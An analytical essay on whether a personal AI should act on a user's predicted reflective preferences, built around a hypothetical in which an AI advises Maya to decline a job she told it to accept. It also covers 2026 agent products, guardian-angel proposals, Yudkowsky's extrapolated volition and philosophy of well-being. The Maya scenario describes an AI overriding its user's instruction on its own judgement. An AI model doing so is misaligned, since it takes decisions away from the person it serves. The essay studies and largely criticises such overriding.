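# Explaining recommendations based on what a user would want on reflection

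## What does it mean to recommend what a user would want on reflection?

A personal AI is an AI system that keeps a lasting model of one user and advises that user or acts on their behalf. It usually works from present preferences, meaning what the user wants now, as shown by what they say or choose. For example, if someone asks for a cheap flight on Friday, the system looks for one. A system with enough information about a person could also work from idealised preferences, that is, what the person would want under better conditions, such as having more information, more time or better self-control. It might then recommend something the user never asked for, or has just ruled out, on the grounds that the user would choose it after thinking it over.

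The idea of acting on what someone would want on reflection is much older than personal AI. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever that person would want with full information. In medicine, when a patient is unconscious, relatives and doctors try to decide as the patient would have decided. Personal AI applies this idea through a system that has access to years of someone's correspondence and can often send messages for them.

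In the easiest case, what a user wants now differs from what they would want on reflection only because they are missing a single fact. Suppose a man with a shellfish allergy orders soup in a restaurant, not knowing that the kitchen makes its stock from prawns. If he knew, he would want something else, and his values and judgement wouldn't have to change. An AI with access to the recipe only has to mention the prawns, and he can immediately check its prediction against what he now wants. If his allergy is mild and he is very hungry, he may keep the soup, in which case he knows the prediction was wrong.

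Most of the cases that matter are harder, because the person already has the facts but lacks time, calm, or the willingness to consider an unwelcome thought. A friend can tell them a fact about prawns, but nobody can do a month of reflection for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, uses "distance" partly to mean how hard it would be to explain such an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

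### What the agents on sale in late 2026 can do

Personal agents came into wide use in the second half of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September, and by November the company counted more than 10 million users, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). Google released a rival, Gemini Spark, earlier in the year and has since renamed it Tasks. Google made it free in six countries in mid-November (Woodward, *Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026). On 3 December, Simons's *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (2026) reported its extension to 184 more markets. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents with overlapping abilities, and Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* compares them with Meta's and Google's.

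Muse stores details from its conversations, including ones the user mentioned only once, and makes suggestions unprompted. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse proposes a menu for a dinner party and accounts for the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It can also book travel, fill in forms, negotiate a bill and, for paying subscribers, telephone a business. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that users can read and edit what Muse has stored, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or delete everything. The user must approve every purchase. For other tasks, the user can give permission in advance and choose how long it lasts, and a separate security agent checks Muse's actions against what the user has allowed. Muse also keeps a full record of what it has done and what it plans to do next. Users can turn the unprompted suggestions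 up, down or off, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026).

Google's agent draws on a wider store of personal data. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a Google help page that uses the agent's old name, lists chats, connected apps, websites where the user has signed in, location and a feature called Personal Intelligence. Google says this feature tailors answers with "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", drawn from sources such as mail, calendar, photos, searches and viewing history. The agent can cancel meetings, reply to emails and delete files, either on a schedule or when an event triggers it. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, buys something, changes the user's data or submits a web form. On the same help page, Google calls Spark experimental and tells users that their active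 supervision is their most important protection. If a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop a mistake.

None of this is a model of what the user would want on reflection. Both products hold information about the user as they are now, and both serve goals the user sets. Meta writes that Muse learns by "reflecting on what matters" to people and turns long-term goals into plans, but these are goals the person has shared with it. For example, a user who shares the goal of moving to another city can expect a plan for the move. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* promises "proactive action on your behalf, under your direction", and "under your direction" is a fair summary of what both companies sell.

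Still, the products come closer to idealised preferences than their feature lists suggest. A user can ask an agent that has read their mail what they would think of a decision in a month, and the language model will produce an answer. Agents that make unprompted suggestions also move in this direction, because they have to guess what the user wants. The investor M.G. Siegler, whom Hindustan Times cited in October, sees the ability to act before anyone asks as the big difference between the new agents and older assistants. Users also give agents real powers fairly quickly. Instinct, a startup whose agent works through text messages, reports that about 40% of its users connect a credit card within three weeks.

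### Two proposals that share a name

Explicit attempts to serve a user's considered wishes exist only as proposals. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, imagines five tools for helping people make decisions they would endorse. The most ambitious is the "guardian angel", an always-on program that runs on top of the user's mail, chat, documents and phone. It would read recent messages, calendar pressure and earlier commitments. Classifiers would then look for common kinds of mistake (legal, financial, interpersonal) and for signs of a "hot state", such as fatigue or hurry, in which the user may decide badly. If a problem looked minor, the program would do nothing or show a small visual cue. If it looked more serious, the program would ask a question or give an explicit warning with detailed analysis, and could optionally alert a third party whom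 the user trusts. Forethought's stated target is "endorsement later, not momentary impulse".

Later endorsement is a practical stand-in for idealised preferences because developers can collect it. For another of its tools, which recommends things to read and watch, Forethought would ask users a few days later which items had been worthwhile. It concedes that people may be poor judges of this even in retrospect, and that a good system needs a lot of data about long-term preferences, which may be hard to gather without already having a good system. People also get used to what they have chosen. Someone who moved away and someone who stayed may each approve of their choice a year later, in which case their approval doesn't show which option either would have picked on reflection.

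Forethought suggests in passing that builders might try to simulate the version of themselves they most endorse, which is the closest it comes to a literal model of the reflective self. It also worries that its angels are close to what it calls "fallen angels", systems that constrain or manipulate people's choices, and it expects some people to find guardian angels paternalistic. Its remedy is partly to change the framing, since people might respond better to "catching silly mistakes" than to "enhancing human judgement". The new label helps only if the tool changes too, because a program that second-guesses a career, unlike one that only catches silly mistakes, is not close to the case of the soup.

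Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) uses the same name for a different design, in which the angel is a language model that developers train on one person's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it can predict what that person would say and plan accordingly. It keeps learning in use, and each correction changes the model itself. By contrast, Branwen, writing in mid-2026 before Muse came out, scornfully describes the memory features of then-current chatbots as typically short text notes that record simple facts such as the user's home city. When the model is unsure, it asks the person. Branwen argues that such a system can do without value extrapolation altogether, because the person whose values are in question is there to answer, and that nobody should trust an angel that never asks. Branwen knows of no acceptable service of this kind on the market, and in summer 2026 was exploring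 only a first prototype, with about a gigabyte of Branwen's own writing as the planned training text.

Branwen's proposal still involves some idealisation. He wants output that makes the user think "that is what I would have said—but better", and he wants the angel to help its user develop ideals and morals. This is fairly harmless for an essay, since a writer can usually recognise a better version of their own argument. But when the decision is about how to live, the user may not yet hold the standard by which the improved decision counts as better. Branwen's answer is to leave the scoring to the user, as the only judge that counts.

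### Maya's job offer

In an invented example, Maya has a personal AI with access to two years of her messages and calendar entries. A company in another city offers her a better-paid job, and she tells the AI to accept. The AI advises her to decline because it predicts that she would decline after a month's reflection. It bases this prediction on her records, which include her regret over an earlier move and her wish to be near her ailing father.

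An agent built like Muse would presumably draft the acceptance, show it to Maya and wait for her approval. Forethought's reflection tool is an AI coach that asks probing questions and leaves the decision with the user. Forethought lists almost the same question as Maya's, whether to take a new job that means moving cities, as a good starting point for the tool. Branwen's model might query Maya if her instruction seemed out of character, and would then train on her answer. Maya's AI goes further than any of these by telling her that she is mistaken about what she would want.

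Its advice contains three separate claims:

- **Maya now:** she regrets the earlier move and wants to be near her father.
- **Maya after reflection:** given a month to think, she would care more about these things than about the salary, and would want to stay.
- **The action:** declining the offer is the way to serve that want.

The claim about Maya now can be wrong because messages are a lopsided record. Many people write to their friends when they are miserable and go quiet when life is fine, so two years of texts may describe three bad weeks in detail and barely mention the good year that followed. Or the regret may be real but have little to do with moving, perhaps because the flat was damp or a relationship was ending.

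Even if the record is accurate, the prediction about reflection may still be wrong. After a month Maya might conclude that she has been using her father's illness as a reason to avoid risk, or that the higher salary would pay for better care for him. Her answer also depends a good deal on how she spends the month. Four weeks of evenings at her father's bedside and four weeks that include a visit to the new city would both count as a month's reflection, but they might lead her to different answers. Somebody has to choose the conditions, and here the AI or its developers chose them rather than Maya.

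The advice can fail at the last claim even if the other two are true. Maya might want, on reflection, to stay near her father, and declining might still be a poor way to get what she wants. She could ask for a later start date or for remote work, or her father might be glad to move with her.

These possible errors add up. If, for illustration, each of the three claims has a 90% chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. So an AI could be quite sure of each claim and still have weak grounds for overruling anyone. The advice might also turn out right by luck, even if one of the claims is false.

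The claims also differ in who could check them. Maya can say whether she regrets the earlier move, and a friend who knows her field could tell her whether asking for remote work is realistic. But nobody has observed what Maya would want after thinking about this offer for a month. The system has to predict that through its extrapolation step, which goes from evidence about the present user to a prediction of idealised preferences. Maya's recommendation depends almost entirely on this step, which is tiny in the case of the man with the soup.

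If an ordinary adviser thought the job was a bad idea, Maya could weigh that as someone else's opinion. Her AI instead appeals to her own authority, recommending that she decline on the grounds that she herself would on reflection. But the only version of Maya who can confirm this has just said the opposite. She may understand every consideration the AI raises, since she knows about her father and remembers the earlier move, and still want the job. Or she may be unable to follow the reasoning, because the prediction comes from patterns across thousands of messages that no short list of reasons would reproduce.

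Her refusal doesn't clearly refute the AI either. The AI predicted what she would want after a month, so her disagreement today doesn't show whether it was right. Waiting a month might help, if the offer stayed open and hearing the prediction at the start didn't influence her conclusion. Meanwhile, the company wants a reply, and the AI is invoking her authority even though she disagrees with it or cannot follow its reasoning.

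## What can be explained when the user cannot follow the full reasoning?

Maya's AI can explain some things to her even if she can't follow all of its reasoning. How much it can explain depends on what is stopping her. She could face at least five obstacles, and teaching removes only some of them.

### Why a user may be unable to follow

A missing fact is the easiest obstacle to remove. The man with the soup only needed to hear about the prawns.

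Lack of time is a harder problem, though some conclusions that take hours to reach take only a minute to check. Someone who has spent an evening with railway timetables can show a friend the best route in seconds. A change of heart can rarely be passed on so quickly. The article *normative extrapolated volition*, which applies Yudkowsky's idea to a single person, describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A one-line summary of that talk would probably not have the same effect. Maya's AI could list her considerations in two minutes, but the month was meant to let her live with them on ordinary days as well as bad ones, and that requires more time.

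A user may also lack a concept that the reasoning depends on. Suppose part of the case against the job is that Maya could apply for a similar one next year but can't get back a year with her father. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value" and have ways of reasoning about it. Someone who has never thought in those terms can learn to in an afternoon and then follow the argument.

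Teaching helps much less when the prediction rests on thousands of weak statistical cues. Suppose Maya's AI starts at even odds and finds 1,000 independent cues in her messages, such as how quickly she answers her father or how she writes about weekends. Each cue multiplies the odds that she would decline by 1.005. Together they raise the odds to 1.005 to the power of 1,000, or about 147 to 1. But any ten of them move the probability only from 50% to just over 51%, so even an honest list of ten reasons would give Maya almost no reason to believe the prediction. She could learn how the multiplication works and still have to take the other 990 cues on trust. And if most of the cues come from the same three bad weeks, they aren't independent, and the real odds might be close to even.

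The last obstacle is that the user may not yet hold the values on which the recommendation depends. Suppose the AI predicts that after a month Maya will care less about professional standing than she does now. She can understand this prediction, but no further explanation would make it a reason for her today. The AI could try to bring the change about, but then it would be altering what she wants rather than explaining the recommendation. *Normative extrapolated volition* distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change a mind, with the extreme case of a spinning pattern of pixels that in effect hacks a human brain. It uses the person's own standards to decide which arguments are valid. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle much when those standards would also change.

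### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn a concept they lack from a machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they took ideas from a program that had learned chess by playing against itself and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

The first job was to find the ideas. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead through a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the team compared the network's internal activity along the line it preferred with its activity along inferior lines. They then searched for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

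*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activity on an inferior one. Each such vector was a candidate concept, something AlphaZero's plan seemed to increase. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished one on positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Many candidates were already familiar or applied to only a single position, so that figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. A second filter kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

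The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles that called for these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%, with individual scores rising from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

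In one puzzle that shows what they were learning, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, then retreats to the grandmaster's square. The small change in Black's pawns weakens the king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they don't normally combine them like this. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

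The result is encouraging but modest. No comparison group did a second set of puzzles without the lesson, so the players may have improved partly because the first round taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The study also counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Even after the lesson, some of the best players alive missed more than half the puzzles.

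People may catch up further over years than over a few puzzles. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence that human Go players improved after superhuman programs arrived, and adds that newer models can justify their moves in English. It is less certain whether those justifications cover the part of the model that drives its superior play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a model of grandmaster strength and found that its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

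Chess also has a score, which Maya's decision lacks. A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's ideas can play it and see whether it wins. According to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), a machine's strategy spreads among people only if they can easily recognise that it works better. Maya could learn from her AI to think as it does. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models teach people their concepts through dialogue and quizzes, and suggests testing whether learners can predict the model's verdict in new cases. Maya might pass easily, guessing that the AI would favour a job twenty minutes from her father and oppose one four hours away. But she could understand the model this well even if it were wrong about her.

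### Fred's boxes and Yudkowsky's distance

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his "volition", since Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows could tell Fred, open both boxes for him, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or destroy box A. Only the first two options show Fred the reason for choosing box B before the helper acts on it.

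Most of the essay is about a far larger case, in which a superintelligent AI would work out what humankind as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky proposes three quantities for judging such an extrapolation, and calls them ad hoc:

- **Spread** is how far the extrapolated wish is unpredictable. If Maya would decline after a month at home but accept after a month that included a visit to the new city, there is a lot of spread.
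- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Maya's wishes would be muddled if she would resent having stayed and would equally resent having left.
- **Distance** covers how firm the steps to the wish are, as well as how hard it would be to explain.

Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision "ground zero" and describes wishes by their distance from it. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, the present person finds the wish "blankly incomprehensible", which is stronger than finding it annoying or outrageous.

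The two boxes are a short-distance case. For a medium-distance one, he imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. AlphaZero's bishop move was perhaps also a medium-distance case, at least for the grandmasters who eventually understood it.

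Distance combines how hard a wish is to explain with how reliable the reasoning behind it is, and the two can vary independently. Every step of a long mathematical proof may be sound even though the proof is very hard to explain. Anybody can understand Maya's recommendation, "you would rather stay near your father", but the steps that lead there from her messages may be unreliable. The labels short, medium and long mostly track how hard a wish is to explain. An AI could therefore describe its advice as short-distance, because Maya would see the point at once, without telling her anything about whether the prediction is sound.

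Yudkowsky also thought that a distant self should have more power to forbid than to command. Distance and spread, he wrote, should weaken "do this" much faster than "Yikes! Don't do that!" In his example, there is an 80% chance that humanity's very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. That may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. The reasoning is that ruling out one narrow set of futures takes less influence than steering everyone into another. He proposed this for the collective wish of humankind, but later in the same essay he made it an optional rule instead of part of the AI's initial design, because it might make early mistakes too hard to correct.

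The asymmetry is still useful for a single user, although it isn't obvious which side Maya's recommendation falls on. "Decline the job" sounds like a warning, but once the AI sends the refusal, the offer is gone. "Don't accept tonight, ask for another two weeks" closes off much less. Which side a recommendation falls on depends on how many options the action removes, however the AI words it. Warnings can also add up to a command. If an AI warns Maya off every job outside her father's town, it has in effect chosen where she will live.

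Yudkowsky says human helpers should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Society makes an exception for parents and their children, which Yudkowsky calls dangerous. Under this rule, if a friend had argued that Maya should stay and she still wanted the job, the friend would have to accept her decision.

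Yudkowsky thinks an AI might be different from a human. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing, so it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky doesn't count giving Fred this genie as helping him, and sees little moral difference between that and shooting him. He concludes that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies", and so they need different precautions.

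That argument gives a personal AI much less licence than it seems to. It depends on a genie so powerful that obeying a request could be lethal, and taking a job in another city won't kill Maya. The AI Yudkowsky had in mind might work from a complete readout of someone's brain, whereas Maya's has two years of messages. A machine may lack the evolved urge to meddle, but its developers have their own interests. The other reason for the rule is that extrapolation is unreliable, and this applies to a machine until someone shows otherwise. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the scheme, even for humankind's collective wish, as too complicated for the first advanced AI that anyone tries to build. For an agent that manages one person's mail, the rule for human friends is the better starting point.

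Yudkowsky doubted that his superintelligent system should explain itself. He guessed that arguing with people or showing them its reasoning would hurt them, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. This concern partly applies to Maya too, since a person who can read what she would conclude after a month of reflection may not bother to reflect. But her AI is proposing to turn down a job in her name based on a forecast that may be wrong, and she has no way to catch the mistake if the AI doesn't explain itself.

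### What the AI could show Maya

The AI could most naturally offer Maya evidence from her own record, such as the dated messages in which she regretted her last move and the calendar entries for her visits to her father. She can check whether she wrote the messages and what she meant by them. If the trouble was the damp flat, she will remember. But she can't see how the AI chose this evidence, and the same two years may include thirty cheerful messages about wanting to live somewhere new. If the prediction came from a thousand weak cues, the quoted messages may also have had little influence on it, which would make the explanation unfaithful.

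When an AI cites old evidence of a preference, it should say how settled it considers the preference, as well as when the evidence dates from. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, marks whether an assistant is entitled to act on what it believes about a user's preference, or should hedge or ask for confirmation. Its categories include established, uncertain and revised preferences. Across eight models, the gap between closed models and those with downloadable weights was 4.2 percentage points for established preferences and 25.3 points for revised ones, so models seem to differ most when a user has changed their mind. Maya's regret may well be a revised preference. If the AI tells her that it treats the regret as settled, she can correct it.

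A contrast relates more directly to Maya's decision. The AI might say, "You would accept if the job let you work from home three days a week." *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms of explanation that people often confuse. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the system chose one option rather than another, and mentions only the points on which they differ. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have produced a different outcome. When there are only two options, as in Maya's case, the two forms are nearly the same. In the paper's experiment, contrastive explanations improved people's own skill at the task more than one-sided explanations did. To produce them, the system had to guess what a typical person would choose.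 Maya's AI doesn't have to guess, because she has said she wants to accept.

Contrasts are useful because Maya can act on them. She can ask the company about remote work, and if it agrees, the AI's objection should disappear. She can also judge whether three days sounds right or whether one would be enough. But "you would accept if" may mean only that the AI's recommendation would flip, which a developer can verify by changing the input and running the system again. It may also mean that Maya herself would accept after reflection, which this test can't verify. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations appeal to developers partly because they can be generated without opening the black box. For the same reason, they can accurately describe how the model behaves without showing why. Many different changes would usually flip a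 recommendation, and the AI decides which one Maya hears about.

The AI could ask her questions instead of telling her things. Would she take the job if her father were well? Would she take it at her present salary? If he got worse during her first month there, would she come back? Each question is small enough for her to answer on the spot, and she is the best available authority on all of them. If she says she would take the job even at her present salary, she and the AI both learn that money isn't what draws her.

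AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls brief prompts that get a person to consider an issue for the first time "one-step hypotheticals". He sees them as a minimal form of extrapolation, because they ask what someone would think about a new question without first making that person wiser or better informed. The prompts have to be short so that they reveal the person's values without changing them. In his scheme, the AI would mostly estimate the answers, since nobody could answer every possible question. It would treat each imagined prompt as the first the person had received in a given period, perhaps a week. He expects the answers to vary with phrasing and timing, and sometimes to contradict one another, but not to be random.

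A chain of such questions breaks that last condition, since by the fifth question Maya has heard the other four. After saying that she would come home if her father got worse, she may feel bound to say that she shouldn't leave, simply to be consistent. A different order might lead her to a different conclusion. She can check each step, but not how the AI chose the questions and their order, so her agreement at the end may be partly a product of the questioning. She could partly guard against this by asking the AI for the chain of questions most likely to lead her to accept.

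A message written as Maya's future self hides the most. It might begin, "It's January. I turned the job down, and I've had lunch with Dad every Sunday since." In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested an elaborate version on 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were facing real decisions. One of the paper's example dilemmas, whether to take a job in New York or stay put, is close to Maya's. Participants named two options. All but the control group then talked for at least seven minutes to one or more avatars of themselves thirty years older, with an aged face and a clone of their voice. Each avatar represented a self who had lived with one of the choices.

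Meeting a single avatar seemed to shift people towards its option. Of those who met only the avatar for their first option, 18.4% moved to that option, against 8.1% of the control group. For the second option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. Both differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 and p = 0.054), although the abstract calls the effect significant. Meeting both avatars had a clearer effect, as 34.2% changed their choice, against 10.8% of the controls. When the system added an avatar for a third option it had invented, 20.0% chose a new option, against 2.7%.

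Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote the avatars to show how each choice could turn out well, and they call them simulations rather than prophecies. The software would have produced a contented older self for whichever option a participant named. If Maya gets a warm message from the version of her who stayed, she learns very little about whether she would be glad to have stayed, because she could also have got a warm message from the version who left. The message may still mention something she hadn't thought of, such as who would drive her father to hospital on weekdays, and she can look into that. Asking for both messages would at least show her how easy they are to write, though in the study the pair of avatars changed the most minds. That result doesn't show whether people decide better after such conversations.

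Finally, the AI could give Maya only a number, such as "I'm 85% sure you would decline." This would acknowledge that the AI might be wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that information about a model's uncertainty can help someone challenge a decision, even though it isn't really an explanation. But Maya can't check the number in this case. She also can't tell from it whether the doubt concerns her regret, her father or the job, so she doesn't know what to argue with. The figure may not reflect the model's internal uncertainty either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric, and that people may trust a precise number too much even when such numbers are accurate on average. Its factuality tests didn't cover subjective advice, which is what Maya is getting.

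The number would be more useful to her if the AI broke it down by what might happen during the month. Suppose it says that she would almost certainly decline if she spent the month at home, but that it can't tell what she would do if she visited the new city. That is a report of spread, and she can act on it without understanding the model, for example by booking a train to the city for Saturday.

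## Must a justification be one the user could come to accept?

Suppose the AI has shown Maya everything it can and she still wants the job, but it has correctly predicted that after a month she would want to stay. Some philosophers hold that what she would want with better information determines what is good for her, even if she can't see it tonight. Others reply that nothing can be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her at all. On the first view, a correct prediction might be all the AI owes her, while on the second it also owes her a reason she could find compelling.

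### The fully informed adviser

Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind the idea that idealised preferences outrank present ones. The first is that a person's good seems to depend on what moves her, since it is hard to say what else it could depend on. The second is that it doesn't seem to depend on just any wish, because people want things out of ignorance, and the wishes they would have if they knew the facts seem better. Theories that combine the two hold that a person's good depends on what would move her if she were fully informed. Rosati (1995) calls them "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

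The best-known version is in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. Roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were about to take A's place.

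Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of him, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even taking into account how unpleasant he would find them. A second traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Experience can partly test the theory in cases like this, because people whose wants match their interests tend to do better by acting on them. Lonnie would learn within hours how his choice turned out, but Maya might need years and would learn only about the option she took.

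On this account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration and other facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, not because Lonnie-Plus thinks so. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where a fully informed observer might put the chance of some event at one in five, but only because the chance is one in five. So "you would want this on reflection" gives Maya a verdict but omits whatever makes it correct. An AI that followed Railton would owe her a true prediction. If it explained itself, it would cite the underlying facts, such as how she coped with the last move and how long her father is likely to need her. Those facts wouldn't have to change her mind. Railton accepts that a person may keep a desire even when she is convinced that full reflection wouldn't support it. He expects her to count this against acting on the desire, but he thinks that may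 be a matter of psychology and not of logic.

A+ advises A on what to do in A's situation, which may differ from what A+ would do himself. A+ already has all the information, for instance, but he may want A to go and get some. Michael Smith, who writes more about reasons for action than about well-being, draws the same distinction with a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player would lose control and hit his opponent if he got that close, so the rational version would advise him to keep away.

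Copying and advice could also lead to different choices for Maya. A Maya with perfect self-control might take the job and travel home every Friday. Suppose the actual Maya's calendar shows that she cancelled half her visits last winter, when her father was twenty minutes away. A system that copied the ideal Maya would accept the offer, while one that followed the ideal Maya's advice might decline it and give the less flattering explanation that it doesn't expect the actual Maya to keep up the visits. She can at least check that explanation against her calendar. "You would decline after a month" blurs the distinction between copying and advice, because it describes what a later Maya would do, not what she would advise. The difference is small when the later Maya has had only an extra month to think, but it grows with every weakness the AI leaves out of its idealised version of her.

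### A good that leaves her cold

Railton himself set a limit on theories of this kind in *Facts and Values*, another 1986 paper. He wrote that nothing is valuable for a person unless it connects with something he would find "in some degree compelling or attractive" if he knew the facts and reasoned well. He thought it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that someone's good might fail to engage him in this way. Philosophers of well-being often cite the remark, but Fanciullo observes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that although many accept it, few agree on what it requires.

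Fanciullo holds that something can be good for a person only if she has some positive feeling in connection with it. In Fanciullo's example, Ann has a tedious job, a manipulative family and a religion that only shames her. She has no positive feeling in connection with any of them, and it would be absurd to insist that they are good for her. A strict reading of Railton's remark explains this with a stronger condition, that nothing can be good for Ann unless she values that very thing. But infants and dogs probably can't value anything in this sense, and an infant's happiness is surely good for it. The strict reading could also imply that someone who enjoys every day of her life, but doesn't value enjoyment, is no better off than someone who spends her life staring at a wall.

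Maya passes either test. She loves her father and likes being near him, so this good isn't alien to her, but she doesn't feel that it outweighs the job. The alienation constraint concerns whether something has any pull on a person, while most real disagreements between a user and a personal AI will be about how much pull it has. An AI could satisfy the constraint by mentioning her father without giving her a reason to rank him above the offer.

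Bernard Williams required a tighter link, but for reasons rather than goods. In his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. These can include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling, and deliberation can correct false beliefs. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and thinks the petrol in front of him is gin, has no reason to drink it. Williams also discusses Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army, though he hates everything about military life. If deliberation couldn't lead Owen from his existing motives to enlisting, his family can call him ungrateful, but they can't truly say that he has a reason to enlist.

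By this standard, there must be a chain of reasoning from something Maya already cares about to the conclusion that she should stay. One may well exist, since she already wants to be near her father. But after four weeks of bad sleep and hospital visits, Maya might no longer want to move to a new city, without having gained any reason to stay. The AI's prediction would then be true, but the AI would have no reason to offer her. A model that based its prediction on many weak cues may not be able to tell whether Maya would be persuaded by reasons or just worn down. Medical ethicists debate a similar problem when a computer predicts an unconscious patient's wishes from data about other people. Williams requires only that the chain of reasoning exist, even if Maya would need a long time to work through it. Still, if the AI can't describe any part of it, she has no grounds for believing that it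 exists.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, derives a related demand from Railton's own theory. A fully informed self can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. Whether a desire would be irrational depends on how I came to have it, so we have to specify how I could rationally acquire it. The information the informed self could reliably convey to me therefore limits what it could reasonably want me to want. If Shemmer is right, what an ideal Maya could want the actual Maya to want depends partly on what anyone can convey to her. But this limits only what the ideal self could want her to want, and milk would still make Lonnie worse even if nobody could explain dehydration to him.

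### Caring about the conditions of reflection

Railton's proviso about knowing the facts and reasoning well leaves a gap that Rosati tried to close in 1996. The fact that a person would be moved under certain conditions matters little to her if she doesn't care about those conditions. Maya might want the job after three glasses of wine, and she wouldn't treat that as news about her good. Rosati therefore imposed two requirements, which Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, sets out:

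- Under ideal conditions for judging, the person would want her actual self to make the choice.
- Under ordinary conditions, she cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

Ordinary conditions are those most people are in most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. Under the second requirement, Maya can be indifferent to a recommendation as long as she isn't indifferent to its source. If she came to see that her better-informed self would want this, she would have some motive to follow the recommendation.

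In practice, the AI should give Maya a say in the method. Asking her is the obvious way to find out whether she cares about it, though caring about a method isn't quite the same as consenting to it. The AI could say, "Would you trust what you concluded after four weeks at home, without visiting the city?" If she says no, she isn't bound by even an accurate forecast of what she would conclude. The AI should ask before either of them knows the result, so that neither can pick the conditions that give the answer they prefer. An AI could also abuse the list of exclusions by ruling that Maya was too excited by the offer for her answer to count, so if it thinks she was, it should ask her again the next morning.

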